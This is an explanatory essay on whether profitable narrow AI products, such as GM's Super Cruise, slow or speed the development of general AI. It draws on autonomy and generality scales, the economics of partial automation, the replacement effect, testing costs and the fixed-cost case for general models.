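# Do Profitable Narrow AI Systems Slow the Push Toward General Ones?

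## The question and the terms it needs

Narrow AI systems do a limited set of tasks, such as driving in one mapped city, welding car bodies or answering a shop's customers. A general system could move between very different tasks without anyone rebuilding it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Several large companies are trying to build AGI, and some researchers think it could be very dangerous, so its timing matters. One view is that narrow systems delay AGI because a firm that earns good money from a limited product has less reason to pay for the hard and uncertain work of building a more general one. The opposite view is that narrow products bring general systems closer by supplying money and data and drawing in competitors.

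General Motors made a choice of this kind in December 2024. It stopped funding the driverless taxis of Cruise, its majority-owned subsidiary, and gave priority to driver assistance, in which the system steers and brakes while a human watches the road and stays responsible. GM (2024) cited the time and money that a taxi business would need and the growing number of competitors. Its driver-assistance product, Super Cruise, stayed on sale, and nearly 750,000 vehicles now have it, according to GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026). GM has also continued to work toward more automation. It plans to let drivers take their eyes off the road on highways from 2028, starting with one electric Cadillac, and in October 2026 it said that pickups and other large SUVs would follow, according to Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026).

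This section separates two questions: whether a firm that earns money from limited AI has good reason to stop there, and whether general systems arrive any later if it does. Answering one does not settle the other. Both questions are unclear because "autonomous", "profitable" and "slow" can each mean several things.

### Autonomy and generality

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a human checking or completing its work. Generality is the range of tasks and settings it can handle without anyone rebuilding it. People often confuse the two, probably because the AI they worry about most would have a lot of both.

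*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores autonomy and generality separately, each from 0 to 5. At autonomy level 2, a system does a range of tasks, but a person has to stay engaged and be ready to take over at any time. At level 4, it does everything itself in certain circumstances, and at level 5 it needs no oversight anywhere. At generality level 1, a system has mastered a single task, such as one game. Level 2 covers a family of closely related tasks, level 3 covers several fields that call for different abilities, level 4 covers most kinds of human cognitive work, and level 5 covers all of them.

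| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| Welding robot in a factory cell | High inside the cell (no published score) | 1 (no published score) |
| Chatbot: OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Robotaxi: Waymo | 4 | 2 |
| Software agent: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 |

The robotaxi is more autonomous than the chatbot but less general. A Waymo car can drive a passenger across town with nobody at the wheel, but it can do nothing else. ChatGPT-3.5 could translate, give advice and write code, but a person had to start each task and check the result. The software agent is an AI agent in the usual sense, a system that carries out a task of many steps by using software or equipment itself. It therefore scores higher than the chatbot on autonomy and the same on generality. Both language models are old now, and a current agent would probably score higher.

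Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not score a welding robot. Its generality is clearly 1, but its autonomy is harder to place. It fits the wording of their level 1, a single automated task, well enough, yet it may weld all night behind a fence with nobody checking each seam, which looks more like level 4. The definition of autonomy given above favors level 4. Autonomy is easier to achieve in a simple, closed setting, so a highly autonomous machine may not be a step toward a general one.

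AGI belongs near the top of the generality scale, though researchers disagree about where it begins. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likens to the levels engineers use for automated driving. The scheme grades both how well a system performs and how much it can do. A "competent" AGI would match the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, and an "expert" one would reach the 90th percentile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the scheme treats autonomy as a separate dimension. A system could therefore, in principle, count as AGI and still wait for a person's approval at every step.

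Morris and colleagues sort systems by breadth into only two groups, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing the degree. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) starts from a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, on the ground that existing tests miss much of that range. The choice of definition affects when AGI counts as achieved, because matching the median skilled adult at most tasks is easier than matching people at nearly all of them. The harder milestone falls somewhere between Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels 4 and 5.

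### Driving levels and the operational design domain

Car engineers have the most exact vocabulary for the limits on where a system works. A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, areas, weather and speeds for which its maker designed the automated driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard reference, gives the example of a truck that carries parts by day from a seaport to a distribution center 30 miles away, using only prescribed roads. It also defines six levels of automation by how driving tasks are divided between the human and the system.

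| Level | What the system does | What the person must do | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or steps in for a moment | All the driving | No domain applies |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The rest of the driving, and supervision | Limited domain |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and step in when needed | Limited domain |
| 3 | All the driving | Take over when the system asks or the car plainly fails | Limited domain |
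| 4 | All the driving, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something fails | Nothing while the system is on | Limited domain |
| 5 | The same as level 4 | Nothing while the system is on | Wherever a typical skilled driver could reasonably drive |

Responsibility here means the job of driving, not legal liability, which SAE International leaves aside. At levels 0 to 2, the human is responsible. At level 3, the system is responsible, with the human as backup, and from level 4 the system is its own backup. Super Cruise fits level 2, since drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. The eyes-off version would be level 3 if the driver must still take over when asked, and level 4 if not.

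Level 4 differs from level 5 only in its limited domain. A level 4 vehicle needs no driver within that domain, which can be tiny. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition for decades. A robotaxi that serves a whole city on open streets also meets it, though this is much harder to achieve. A level 5 car has no set domain, although even it may pull over in a white-out snowstorm, as a sensible human would. It would still score 2 for generality on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, because it would do nothing but drive.

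SAE International concedes that the division of work between human and system is "orthogonal" to the conditions in which the system works, and that its levels combine the two into one scale for simplicity. It also warns that the numbers don't imply an order of merit or of deployment, but many people still read them as a ladder on which a firm at level 2 or 4 has stopped short of the top. A footnote in the standard adds that a manufacturer may limit a domain because of revenue and risk, and not only because of what the technology can do. A small service area is therefore weak evidence about what a firm could build.

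### Three meanings of "profitable"

Suppose, with invented figures, that a robotaxi takes in $90,000 a year in fares and costs $60,000 a year to run, including electricity, cleaning, repairs, remote staff and wear on the car. People who call such a service profitable often mean only that each car brings in more than it costs to run, in this case $30,000 a year more. Operating profit is what remains after development costs are also subtracted. A firm with 1,000 of these cars makes $30 million a year on them, but if it spends $500 million a year on engineers, maps and testing, it has an operating loss of $470 million. With the same earnings per car and development spending, it would need nearly 16,700 cars to break even.

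Some profit is only expected. Claims Journal reported that the bank UBS forecasts GM's digital revenue will grow from $3.2 billion in 2026 to $9.6 billion in 2036, and that the consultancy PwC puts margins on software-related services as high as 30% to 40%, against about 10% on selling vehicles. If both estimates hold, GM would make roughly $3 billion to $4 billion a year from digital services by 2036. Its current profit from them is harder to estimate, because the figures reported are for prices and deferred revenue. A Super Cruise plan starts at $39.99 a month, but buyers get the first three years with the car. InsideEVs reported that GM expects its deferred revenue from software, which is payment for services it has yet to deliver, to reach $7.5 billion in 2026.

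A firm with a healthy operating profit can be content with its current business. A firm that makes money on each car but loses money overall has a strong reason to expand, because each additional car helps pay the engineers it already employs. Expected profit can attract investment years before the product pays for itself. So the argument that narrow success leads firms to stop requires an operating profit, or at least a good prospect of one without further expansion, while the argument that narrow success pays for general research requires only expected profit.

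### Three meanings of "slow"

"Slowing the push toward AGI" may mean that one firm stops pursuing AGI, that money and people leave general research, or that AGI arrives later. Only the last directly affects how long the world has to prepare.

If four firms each spend $5 billion a year on general research, and AGI needs another $100 billion of it, they will together reach AGI in five years. Suppose one firm then finds a profitable narrow product at the very start and gives up general research. If the other three carry on as before, total spending drops to $15 billion a year and AGI takes six years and eight months. But if they hire the engineers who have become available and raise their own spending by a third, the total returns to $20 billion a year and AGI still arrives in five years, even though one firm has stopped general research.

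In practice, firms' contributions to research do not add up so neatly. Losing a firm slows progress by less than its share of the spending if others duplicate its work, and by more if it alone has an important idea. GM's retreat from robotaxis has an even less direct connection to the date of AGI. Cruise worked on driving, so its closure reduced funding for general research only to the extent that work on driverless cars produces methods useful elsewhere.

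### How a narrow product can affect general research

Diversion is the movement of money, staff or computing power from general research to narrow products. For example, an engineer who spends a year teaching a system one company's refund rules can't work on a more general model during that time. The funding effect occurs when a firm pays for general research with income from narrow products or with investment that this income attracts. One product can have both effects. If it takes $200 million a year away from general research and brings in $1 billion, general research has a net gain when the firm spends more than a fifth of that $1 billion on it.

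A narrow product can also supply data and methods for later systems. GM's customers have driven a billion miles hands-free with Super Cruise, and GM (2026) says that what it learns from them is speeding up its work on more autonomous cars. This is GM's account of its own product, and it describes a benefit only to driving.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation, AI risk researcher Cotra and computer scientist Narayanan disagree about how much such transfer matters for AGI. Narayanan holds that AI can learn to handle rare and awkward cases, but that it will often have to learn them slowly, by doing real tasks inside real organizations. If he is right, firms have to build narrow products before general ones, and selling the narrow ones helps them gather what they need to go further. Cotra worries that AI companies are "making a beeline" for a very general system and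 might train it almost entirely on simulations and their own internal use. In that case, a boom in narrow products would neither help nor hinder those companies much, because the products would give them little that they need. Both agree that if skills learned from games, code and simulations carry over well to messy real tasks, the speed limit is weaker than Narayanan thinks.

Competition can help push a company out of one kind of automation and further into another, as it has with GM. The company named a crowded market among its reasons for leaving robotaxis. Sam Abuelsamid, a market analyst quoted in Claims Journal, considers its new car software crucial to competing with Tesla and Chinese carmakers.

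Any single case therefore needs four questions: whether the narrow product was profitable, and in which sense; what the firm did next; why it did so; and what other firms did. A firm may stop because its narrow product satisfies it, because the wider one costs too much, or because a competitor is too far ahead. Only the first reason supports the idea that narrow profits hold firms back. GM's stated reasons in 2024 were cost and competition. Other firms' responses matter because when a firm leaves a field, its rivals may gain its customers and engineers.

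## Why a firm might stop: the rising cost of reliability

An AI system that gets nearly all cases right may cost many times more than one that gets most of them right. A firm can therefore save money by having AI do part of a task and paying people to do the rest, which economists call partial automation. Such a firm has stopped short of full autonomy, since people still complete the system's work. It may still pursue generality, though, because it could use the same partial help on many different tasks.

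### How accurate should the system be?

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model a firm that can choose any level of accuracy, from no AI at all up to a system as accurate as its workers. Suppose a task costs the firm L in labor. AI could in principle take over a share δ of that labor, such as reading an X-ray but not talking to the patient. At a given accuracy the AI saves a fraction r of that share, and building and running it costs κ. The firm's total cost is then:

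C = L(1 − δr) + κ

Greater accuracy raises both r and κ, and the firm looks for the accuracy at which C is lowest.

The cost κ climbs steeply because of scaling laws, the regular patterns by which AI models improve as developers increase data, training computation and model size. Each increase helps less than the one before. Li and colleagues measured this by adapting an image-recognition model to new tasks under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories, and fitting a formula to the results. The formula implies that using four times the data and a hundred times the training computation raises the labor saved from 80% to 91% for a task with two categories, and from 35% to 75% for a task with 500.

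To find r, they have to turn accuracy into working time. They do it with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A task with ten equally likely answers has an entropy of ln 10, about 2.3, and a task with two has ln 2, about 0.7. A related measure, cross-entropy loss, gives the uncertainty that remains once the AI has assigned a probability to each answer. Workers make mistakes too, so the AI only has to bring the loss down to the level that matches their usual error rate. The labor saved is the part of that distance that the AI covers, up to a maximum of 1:

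r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

H_task is the uncertainty at the start of a task, H_AI is the uncertainty that remains after the AI has worked on it, and H_req is the uncertainty that remains after a typical worker has. A task with ten equally likely answers starts with an uncertainty of about 2.3, the natural log of ten. Suppose, with invented figures, that workers reduce this to 0.2 and the AI reduces it to 0.8. Workers then remove 2.1 and the AI removes 1.5, so the AI saves about 71% of the labor it could save on that task. If the task is looking at images, and this makes up 60% of the job, the AI saves about 43% of the labor in the whole job.

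Each unit of uncertainty that the AI removes saves the same amount of labor but costs more to remove than the last one. The firm should keep improving the system until the saving and the cost are equal:

δL / (H_task − H_req) = the cost of removing one more unit of uncertainty

If the saving still exceeds the cost when the AI becomes as accurate as the workers, the firm automates that share of the task fully. If the cost overtakes the saving before then, the firm stops at that point and people do the rest of the work. If the system costs more than it saves at every level of accuracy, the firm uses no AI. This often happens because the firm must pay an engineering team however accurate the system is.

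The step from entropy to working time is the shakiest part of the model. Psychologists have found that the time people take to make a choice rises in proportion to its entropy, but much of that evidence comes from quick reactions, not from work like a radiologist's. The formula also assumes that a person can take over exactly where the AI stopped. Suppose an AI gets 90 cases in 100 right. If it flags the ten it can't handle, people do only those ten. If its mistakes look like its successes, someone has to check all 100. When a check takes 30% as long as doing the case, checking all 100 takes as much labor as doing 30 cases, and redoing the failures adds ten more, so the AI saves 60% of the labor instead of 90%. A system that fails predictably can therefore be worth much more than an equally accurate one that doesn't. In a paper that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes, Narayanan,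 his collaborator Sayash Kapoor and others propose that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

### One firm or many

Li and colleagues applied their model to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They took 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations from a US Labor Department database and asked 3,778 people who knew the work how often workers make mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated how many separate judgments each task involves and how many categories each judgment has, and five researchers checked its answers. If every firm builds its own systems, automation is cost-effective for only about 11% of the wages and benefits paid for this visual work. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of that and full automation for 2.4.

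Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome, not only a stage toward full automation. Their own estimates support this less strongly than it may seem. At firm level, the usual outcome is no automation, which holds for work that accounts for 89% of the pay. The main obstacle is the fixed cost of engineers, about $3.5 million over a system's five-year life, and the rising cost of accuracy has little effect. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. At Li and colleagues' fixed cost, a bakery would need more than 250 such bakers for the savings to cover the engineers alone.

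Firms that share a system share this cost. If all the firms in an industry group use one system for each task, the share of pay worth automating rises from 11% to 97%. If the whole US economy does so, it reaches 99.6%, and nearly all of that (95.8%) is full automation. This follows from the condition for stopping, because pooling many firms multiplies L, and with it the saving from each improvement, but hardly changes the cost of making it. Li and colleagues treat the economy-wide case as an upper bound, since it requires one system to suit everyone. But even at the industry level, the systems they class as partial automation would do 93% of the visual work on average.

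According to Brookings, some of the same researchers had earlier estimated that 23% of the work was worth automating for firms on their own, and up to 88% with shared systems. The firm-level figure is evidently rough, since it halved between the two studies. Both studies still find that most of the work becomes worth automating once firms share systems.

Even at the industry level, the complexity of tasks affects how much work AI would take over. AI would handle 24% of an airport security screener's working time, almost all of it through full automation, because none of the screening tasks involves more than about 15 categories. Zoologists who identify and count animals may have to tell apart 250 or more categories, and AI would handle about 6% of their time without fully automating any of their tasks.

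The estimates are partly out of date because the largest model that Li and colleagues tested had 88 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. They note that much larger models would "trivially achieve full automation" of tasks of reasonable complexity. The steep part of the cost curve therefore applies to a firm that adapts a small model to its own work. A firm that rents a large general model may start past that part of the curve, but would still have to fit the model into its business.

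Li and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell general models to many customers at a price per use. A bakery or an insurer that decides 90% accuracy is enough doesn't affect general research unless its supplier also stops improving the models. The supplier has a much stronger reason to continue, because it serves many customers.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system's error rate is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power 0.3. Halving the error rate then takes about ten times as much money (2^(1/0.3)). Suppose also that a system with a 10% error rate costs $50,000 a year, and that the task costs each firm $10 million a year in labor. The AI saves a share of that labor cost equal to one minus the error rate.

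| Error | Cost of system per year | Labor saved, one firm | Net gain, one firm | Net gain, 100 firms sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.05 million | $9.00 million | $8.95 million | $900 million |
| 5% | $0.50 million | $9.50 million | $9.00 million | $949 million |
| 2.5% | $5.1 million | $9.75 million | $4.7 million | $970 million |
| 1.25% | $51 million | $9.88 million | −$41 million | $936 million |

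Cutting the error from 10% to 5% costs a single firm $454,000 more and saves it $500,000, so it only just pays. The next halving would cost $4.6 million and save $250,000, so the firm stops at 5%. A supplier that serves 100 such firms can spend the same $4.6 million to save its customers $25 million, and it goes on to 2.5%. Then it stops as well, because another halving would cost $46 million and save $12.5 million. (If they could pick any error rate, and not only successive halvings, the firm would choose about 6.6% and the supplier about 2.3%.)

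A hundred times the demand thus leads to only one more halving of the error rate. Whether that is enough for full automation depends on how accurate the workers are. If they make mistakes in 3% of cases, the supplier's system is more accurate than they are, but the single firm's is less accurate.

Partial automation can be a firm's best choice for years and still be temporary, because the stopping point moves as prices fall. The single firm would go on to 2.5% once the cost of each level of accuracy had dropped about eighteenfold. Li and colleagues assume that the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.22 each year, and at that pace the drop would take about 15 years. If better algorithms and cheaper data halved the whole cost every year, it would take a little over four.

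The example also assumes that a mistake costs only the labor of doing the case again, but it often costs much more. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan said that tools that research a question and write a report were more useful than agents that go shopping because of the cost of errors. A reader can ignore a bad paragraph, but a wrong purchase costs money. If each percentage point of error did $2 million of damage a year, the single firm in the example would pay for the next halving after all. A small improvement can also be worth a lot where the best product takes most of the market, as in web search. The forum post *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems* acknowledges, as an objection to its own case, that going from 97% to 98% might transform profits even if going from 96% to 97% did not.

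A firm that can't tolerate mistakes can also avoid them by making the problem easier. It can keep its cars to certain roads, or let its customer-service agent handle refunds but not complaints. GM limits where Super Cruise works and also requires a driver to keep watching. The cost of accuracy gives a firm a reason to stay narrow because every new setting brings its own rare cases. After making its system reliable in one setting, the firm has to pay again for the next, unless what the system has learned carries over.

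### Profits that a better product would replace

A firm may also hold off on building a better system, even one it could afford, because the system would take customers from its existing profitable product. The economist Kenneth Arrow analyzed this incentive, now called the replacement effect, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Suppose a firm earns $400 million a year from a narrow product. A general successor would earn $1 billion a year, and developing it would cost $650 million a year over its lifetime. Because the firm would lose its old profit, it would gain only $600 million a year, less than the development cost, so it waits. A newcomer with no existing profit to lose would gain the full $1 billion and go ahead.

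In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied that the old profit may not last. If a rival would otherwise enter with a general product, earn $700 million and leave the firm $100 million, moving first earns the firm $1,000 million instead of $100 million. That $900 million gain is enough for it to invest. It would even outbid the rival, for whom entry is worth only $700 million, because one firm alone earns more than two competing firms earn together. If investing would keep the rival out, the firm's expected gain is $600 million plus $300 million times the chance of entry, so any chance above one in six is enough to justify investing.

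The reply works only if the firm can keep the rival out by moving first. Gilbert and Newbery had patents in mind, and no patent could reserve general AI for one company. Suppose the rival will enter whatever the firm does, and the firm would earn $500 million if it invests and $100 million if it doesn't. Investing then adds only $400 million, which is less than the development cost, so the firm stays with its narrow product. Competition therefore gives a firm a reason to continue if it can keep the rival out, but may be a reason to stop if it can't. GM mentioned growing competition when it left robotaxis, which fits the second case.

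The replacement effect is therefore a fair explanation of why a comfortable firm might stop, but a poor one of why a whole field would. It applies only when the firm faces little threat and the general product would replace the narrow one. In the example, the newcomer has the strongest incentive when the established firm has stopped.

### Learning from real use

Reliability may also take time that money can't easily shorten. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". They divide the spread of a technology into stages, each with its own delays. In a set of slides with the same title, Narayanan uses AI coding as an example. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is a product, and people who make simple apps with it are early adopters. He sees a big gap between the model and the product.

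Part of the gap comes from situations that developers didn't foresee. Driverless cars took much longer than people expected because so many odd things happen on roads, and AI tools for predicting sepsis have often failed in real hospitals, according to an account of the essay in Prospect. Developers learn about such failures by deploying the product, then waiting for enough data and finding customers who will tolerate the mistakes. Both are easier with a narrow product, whose developers can write extra code for the awkward cases they know about. A firm that starts with a narrow product hasn't necessarily given up on generality.

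Narayanan and Kapoor also see AI developers moving their effort from models to products. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology (September 2025), they give the example of GPT-5, which chose automatically between a fast model and one that reasons at length. Nearly a year after OpenAI first released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day, and the automatic choice raised that share sharply. OpenAI was also sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. This is some evidence that products divert effort from models, because those engineers aren't designing the next model. But GPT-5 was itself a general model, and a company can hire product engineers without cutting its research.

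Their main claim is that AI will affect society gradually "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", because organizations, habits and laws change slowly. They apply this to AI that improves its own design too, since a better design wouldn't remove bottlenecks outside the system. They add that their thesis may be wrong, and is more likely to be if AI does come to improve itself. A reader could accept all of this and still expect a laboratory to build AGI soon. The claim bears on the timing of AGI only if developers need real-world use to make general systems, and Cotra disagrees that they do.

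One of her objections is that skills learned in simulation may carry over to real work. In her illustration, 10 million practice runs on video games might reduce the number of real cases needed to learn a lawyer's work from 10 million to 10,000. A firm collecting 10,000 cases a month would then need one month instead of 83 years.

She also doubts that reliability has to come from working through rare cases one by one. People cope with strange situations partly because they notice and correct their own mistakes. Cotra thinks AI systems were still worse than people at this and at learning from a few examples, and that much of the reliability problem might go away once they caught up. In the worked example, the exponent of 0.3 would then no longer hold, and halving the error again might cost very little.

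The third objection is about motives. Cotra thinks the leading companies regard a truly general system as the "grand prize" and put just enough into products to keep investors interested. They might not bother to perfect a personal assistant now if a more capable system would make the job easy later. Narayanan agrees that this is their strategy and says some executives have stated it openly, but he thinks the companies have had to put much more work into products than they had hoped.

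Narayanan named results that would change his mind. They included an agent that did a task such as shopping reliably, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, and a real-world skill, such as driving, that developers had produced mostly in the laboratory. In April 2025 he had seen no sign that more computing alone would make agents reliable. Agents have improved much since then, so his tests are now more useful than that assessment.

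Research on driving comes close to meeting the second test. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving system entirely in simulation, where copies of it drove 1.6 billion kilometers among one another, and they report that its driving was robust and looked natural. This is good evidence that a system can learn a great deal about traffic without real traffic, but a firm still wouldn't know how often such a car would crash in a real city.

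Robotaxi companies use both methods. Waymo (2026) considers it impossible to find every rare event on the road, so it uses simulation to discover some of them before its cars meet them. A separate AI system looks for bad driving in the millions of miles its cars drive each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles, freeing engineers to work on the hardest cases. Simulation evidently loosens Narayanan's limit on how fast AI can progress in driving, though Waymo still drives on real roads. Traffic also obeys physical laws that a simulator can copy, whereas an office with unwritten rules and difficult customers is probably harder to simulate.

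### The cost of testing a general system

Software firms usually test a product on its intended tasks and rerun all the tests before releasing a new version. According to *Practical/economic reasons*, this is much easier for a system with a few tasks than for one meant to do anything. A firm might therefore prefer narrow systems even if a general one were no harder to build.

The rarer failures must be, the more tests a system needs. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tries, testers need about 3,000 consecutive tries without a failure. For less than once in a million, they need about three million. Testers can't require that a system never fail, at least in an open setting. A researcher named Corso told Stanford HAI that in a city "you can always find some pathological situation" that makes a driverless car crash. Testers therefore look for the most likely failures,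 then estimate how probable each kind is.

A general system that does 100 tasks costs more to test than 100 narrow systems that do one each, even though both approaches initially need 300,000 tries at 3,000 per task. When the developer changes the general system's model, any of the 100 tasks may get worse, so the developer has to repeat all 300,000 tries. A change to one narrow system requires only 3,000. A general agent may also combine tasks, and 100 tasks make 4,950 pairs. Its users will also think of tasks that aren't among the 100.

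Firms can avoid some of this cost. If success at one task is good evidence of success at similar ones, testers can sample tasks instead of trying them all. Tests are cheap to repeat when a computer can check the answer, as it often can with code, but much less so when each trial needs a real patient or a real road. Many uses don't need high reliability, because a person will read the result before acting on it.

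A developer can also sell a general model without proving it safe for every use, by testing a few uses itself and leaving each customer to test the rest. A hospital would pay to check whether the model reads scans well enough, and a bank would do the same for loan applications. Testing costs therefore give a developer much more reason to limit how it deploys a general model than to avoid building one. They would hold back general research mainly where a developer had to test for every possible use before release, or was liable for whatever its customers did with the model.

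## Why a firm might go on: the returns to generality

Returns to generality are the extra profit a firm makes from one system that does many tasks, compared with separate systems for each. They come from what the tasks have in common. A model that understands English can work for a bank, a hospital and a travel agency, and its developer pays to teach it English only once. These returns give a firm a reason to build more general systems, while the rising cost of accuracy gives it a reason to stay narrow. Their size depends on how much the tasks share and how many tasks remain to automate.

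### General ability as a collection of services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler doubts that anyone needs a single general system. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes that AI could come to do everything people do through a large collection of limited services, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task, such as translating a text, that a system performs for a person or another program. Large services use smaller ones, as a self-driving car relies on separate systems for perception and planning.

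The collection becomes general because it includes services that develop new ones. Suppose a port wants AI to inspect its cranes. Some services would work out what the port needs, ask about anything unclear and suggest designs. Others would build and test the inspection system, monitor it in use and produce upgrades. The finished system would only inspect cranes, but the same development services would build a different system for another customer. Drexler regards this open-ended ability to develop new capabilities as general intelligence, and he treats "comprehensive" in his term as equivalent to "general" in AGI.

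Drexler's argument relies on a difference between learning and competence. People learn as they work, but a developer can train an AI system, freeze it and sell copies. A translation company gains nothing by giving its translation system the ability to learn other trades. Drexler concluded that companies would have little practical reason to build what he called AGI agents, single systems that improve themselves and pursue goals in the wider world. He still thought someone would probably build one unless others prevented it, because so many people want to.

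If Drexler is right, a firm could stay narrow forever without delaying general capability, because its product would be part of a collection of services that together did nearly all cognitive work. Such a collection would affect the world much as AGI would.

Drexler expected services as different as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design to be "substantially distinct computational systems". His report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its language model GPT-2, but a single language model can now translate, write code and answer legal questions. Drexler's discussion of translation suggests why. The task is limited to turning one text into another, but he pointed out that knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry could improve the result. A developer that has paid to train a model with such broad knowledge already has much of what it needs for other products.

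In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of his later essays, Drexler observes that AI systems with many components have become dominant and that AI agents mostly organize work on particular tasks. This fairly describes how firms use AI, but the components are often copies of one general model with different instructions, so narrow services can still depend on investment in a general model.

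The AI researcher Richard Ngo foresaw part of this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). People use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. Ngo argued that if many services also need similar faculties, combining those services in one system would probably be more efficient, especially if that system could learn new tasks quickly. He also doubted that difficult work divides neatly into parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how a service that understood the ideas would pass that understanding to a service that wrote essays. He was still sympathetic to Drexler's view that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before one system could do nearly all of them.

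### How lumpy are tasks and innovations?

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson traces this disagreement to the size of natural "lumps", sets of tasks that would be much less efficient to split among several services. Reading X-rays and booking appointments probably don't form a lump, because a hospital loses little by using a different system for each. Planning a treatment and adjusting it as test results arrive may well form one. Drexler expects most lumps to be small, while Ngo and other critics expect some very large ones.

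Innovation can be lumpy too, if progress comes mainly from a few big advances. Hanson has long argued that progress rarely happens this way, so he doubts that one AI project could suddenly improve itself far beyond all the others. Tasks can be lumpy without innovation being lumpy, and vice versa. Many small discoveries could lead to one system that does everything, or a single breakthrough could make thousands of separate systems cheaper.

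Hanson leans toward Drexler's view on tasks because of what economists know about the size of firms. A firm usually does work itself if the work must be closely coordinated with its main decisions or is hard to describe in a contract, and it buys the rest. A carmaker designs its own cars but buys its office paper. Hanson writes that without such reasons to be big, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. He thinks people who expect one unified AI are repeating the old mistake of overestimating how easily firms and software can grow without dividing into parts.

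Hanson also quotes a critic, the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who drew the opposite lesson from deep learning. In several fields, a system trained from raw input to final output had beaten systems that engineers assembled from separately designed parts. Hanson replies that even the best AI systems have a lot of internal structure and that larger ones will need more. He may be right, but that doesn't settle the economic question, because developers pay for training runs and a model with many specialized parts can still need only one.

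### The fixed-cost rule

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Suppose that automating any task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while general intelligence costs $999 billion to create and $1 billion to adapt to each task. Automating one task costs $1 trillion either way. The general system is cheaper for two or more tasks, since automating two costs $1.001 trillion with it and $2 trillion with separate systems.

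The example also shows how a shared cost could make automation sudden. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on separate systems, it would automate one task in the first year and one more in the second. If it spent the same amount on the general system, it would automate one task in the first year and 1,000 in the second. Actual progress should be less abrupt, because real models have become general gradually and each generation has had paying uses before the next one arrived.

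The comparison works for any costs. Let F be the fixed cost of the general system, s the cost of a separate system for one task, and g the cost of adapting the general system to one task. For n tasks, separate systems cost ns and the general system costs F + ng. The general system is cheaper when:

n > F / (s − g)

In the trillion-dollar example, F / (s − g) is exactly 1, as it is whenever the first task costs the same by either route. The threshold would still be one task if the general system cost $500 billion and each adaptation another $500 billion, so the result doesn't depend on the shared cost being so large. It depends on the doubtful assumption that a general system and its first adaptation together cost no more than a single narrow system. In practice they probably cost much more.

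A more realistic firm might pay $100 million to build a general system, $1 million to adapt it to each task, and $10 million for each separate system. The first task would cost $101 million with the general system and $10 million with a separate one. The threshold is 100/9, or about 11.1, so the general system is cheaper from 12 tasks on. For 20 tasks, it costs $120 million, against $200 million for separate systems.

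The rule also requires that adapting the general system cost less than starting from scratch. A model trained on text may contain a great deal of information about welding but be of little help to a robot arm that repeats one weld. If g is as large as s, no number of such tasks will repay the fixed cost.

### When a firm already has narrow systems

Suppose the same firm has already automated 10 of its 20 tasks separately. It can't recover the money it spent on those systems, so it compares only the remaining costs. Ten more separate systems cost $100 million, while the general system and ten adaptations cost $110 million. Staying narrow is now cheaper, although the firm would have chosen the general system if it had started with all 20 tasks still to automate. In this case, the firm's narrow success keeps it from building the general system, even though it calculates correctly.

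A firm can also reach this position by considering one task at a time. Each time, it can spend $10 million on a separate system or $101 million on a general one, so it picks the separate system. After 20 decisions, it has spent $200 million automating tasks that a general system could have automated for $120 million.

But the advantage of staying narrow is small in this example, and several ordinary changes would reverse it. For example, two new tasks would bring the number left to 12, and separate systems would then cost $120 million while the general one would cost $112 million. A firm that keeps finding new uses for AI may therefore pass the threshold again, however many tasks it has already automated.

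Tasks too small to justify their own system also strengthen the case for the general one. Say a task is worth $3 million to the firm. A separate system would lose $7 million on it, so the firm leaves the work to people. Adapting the general system would cost only $1 million, for a net gain of $2 million. Six such tasks would outweigh the general system's $10 million disadvantage, and a large company probably has many more. The bakery that couldn't afford its own system for checking ingredients has a task of this kind.

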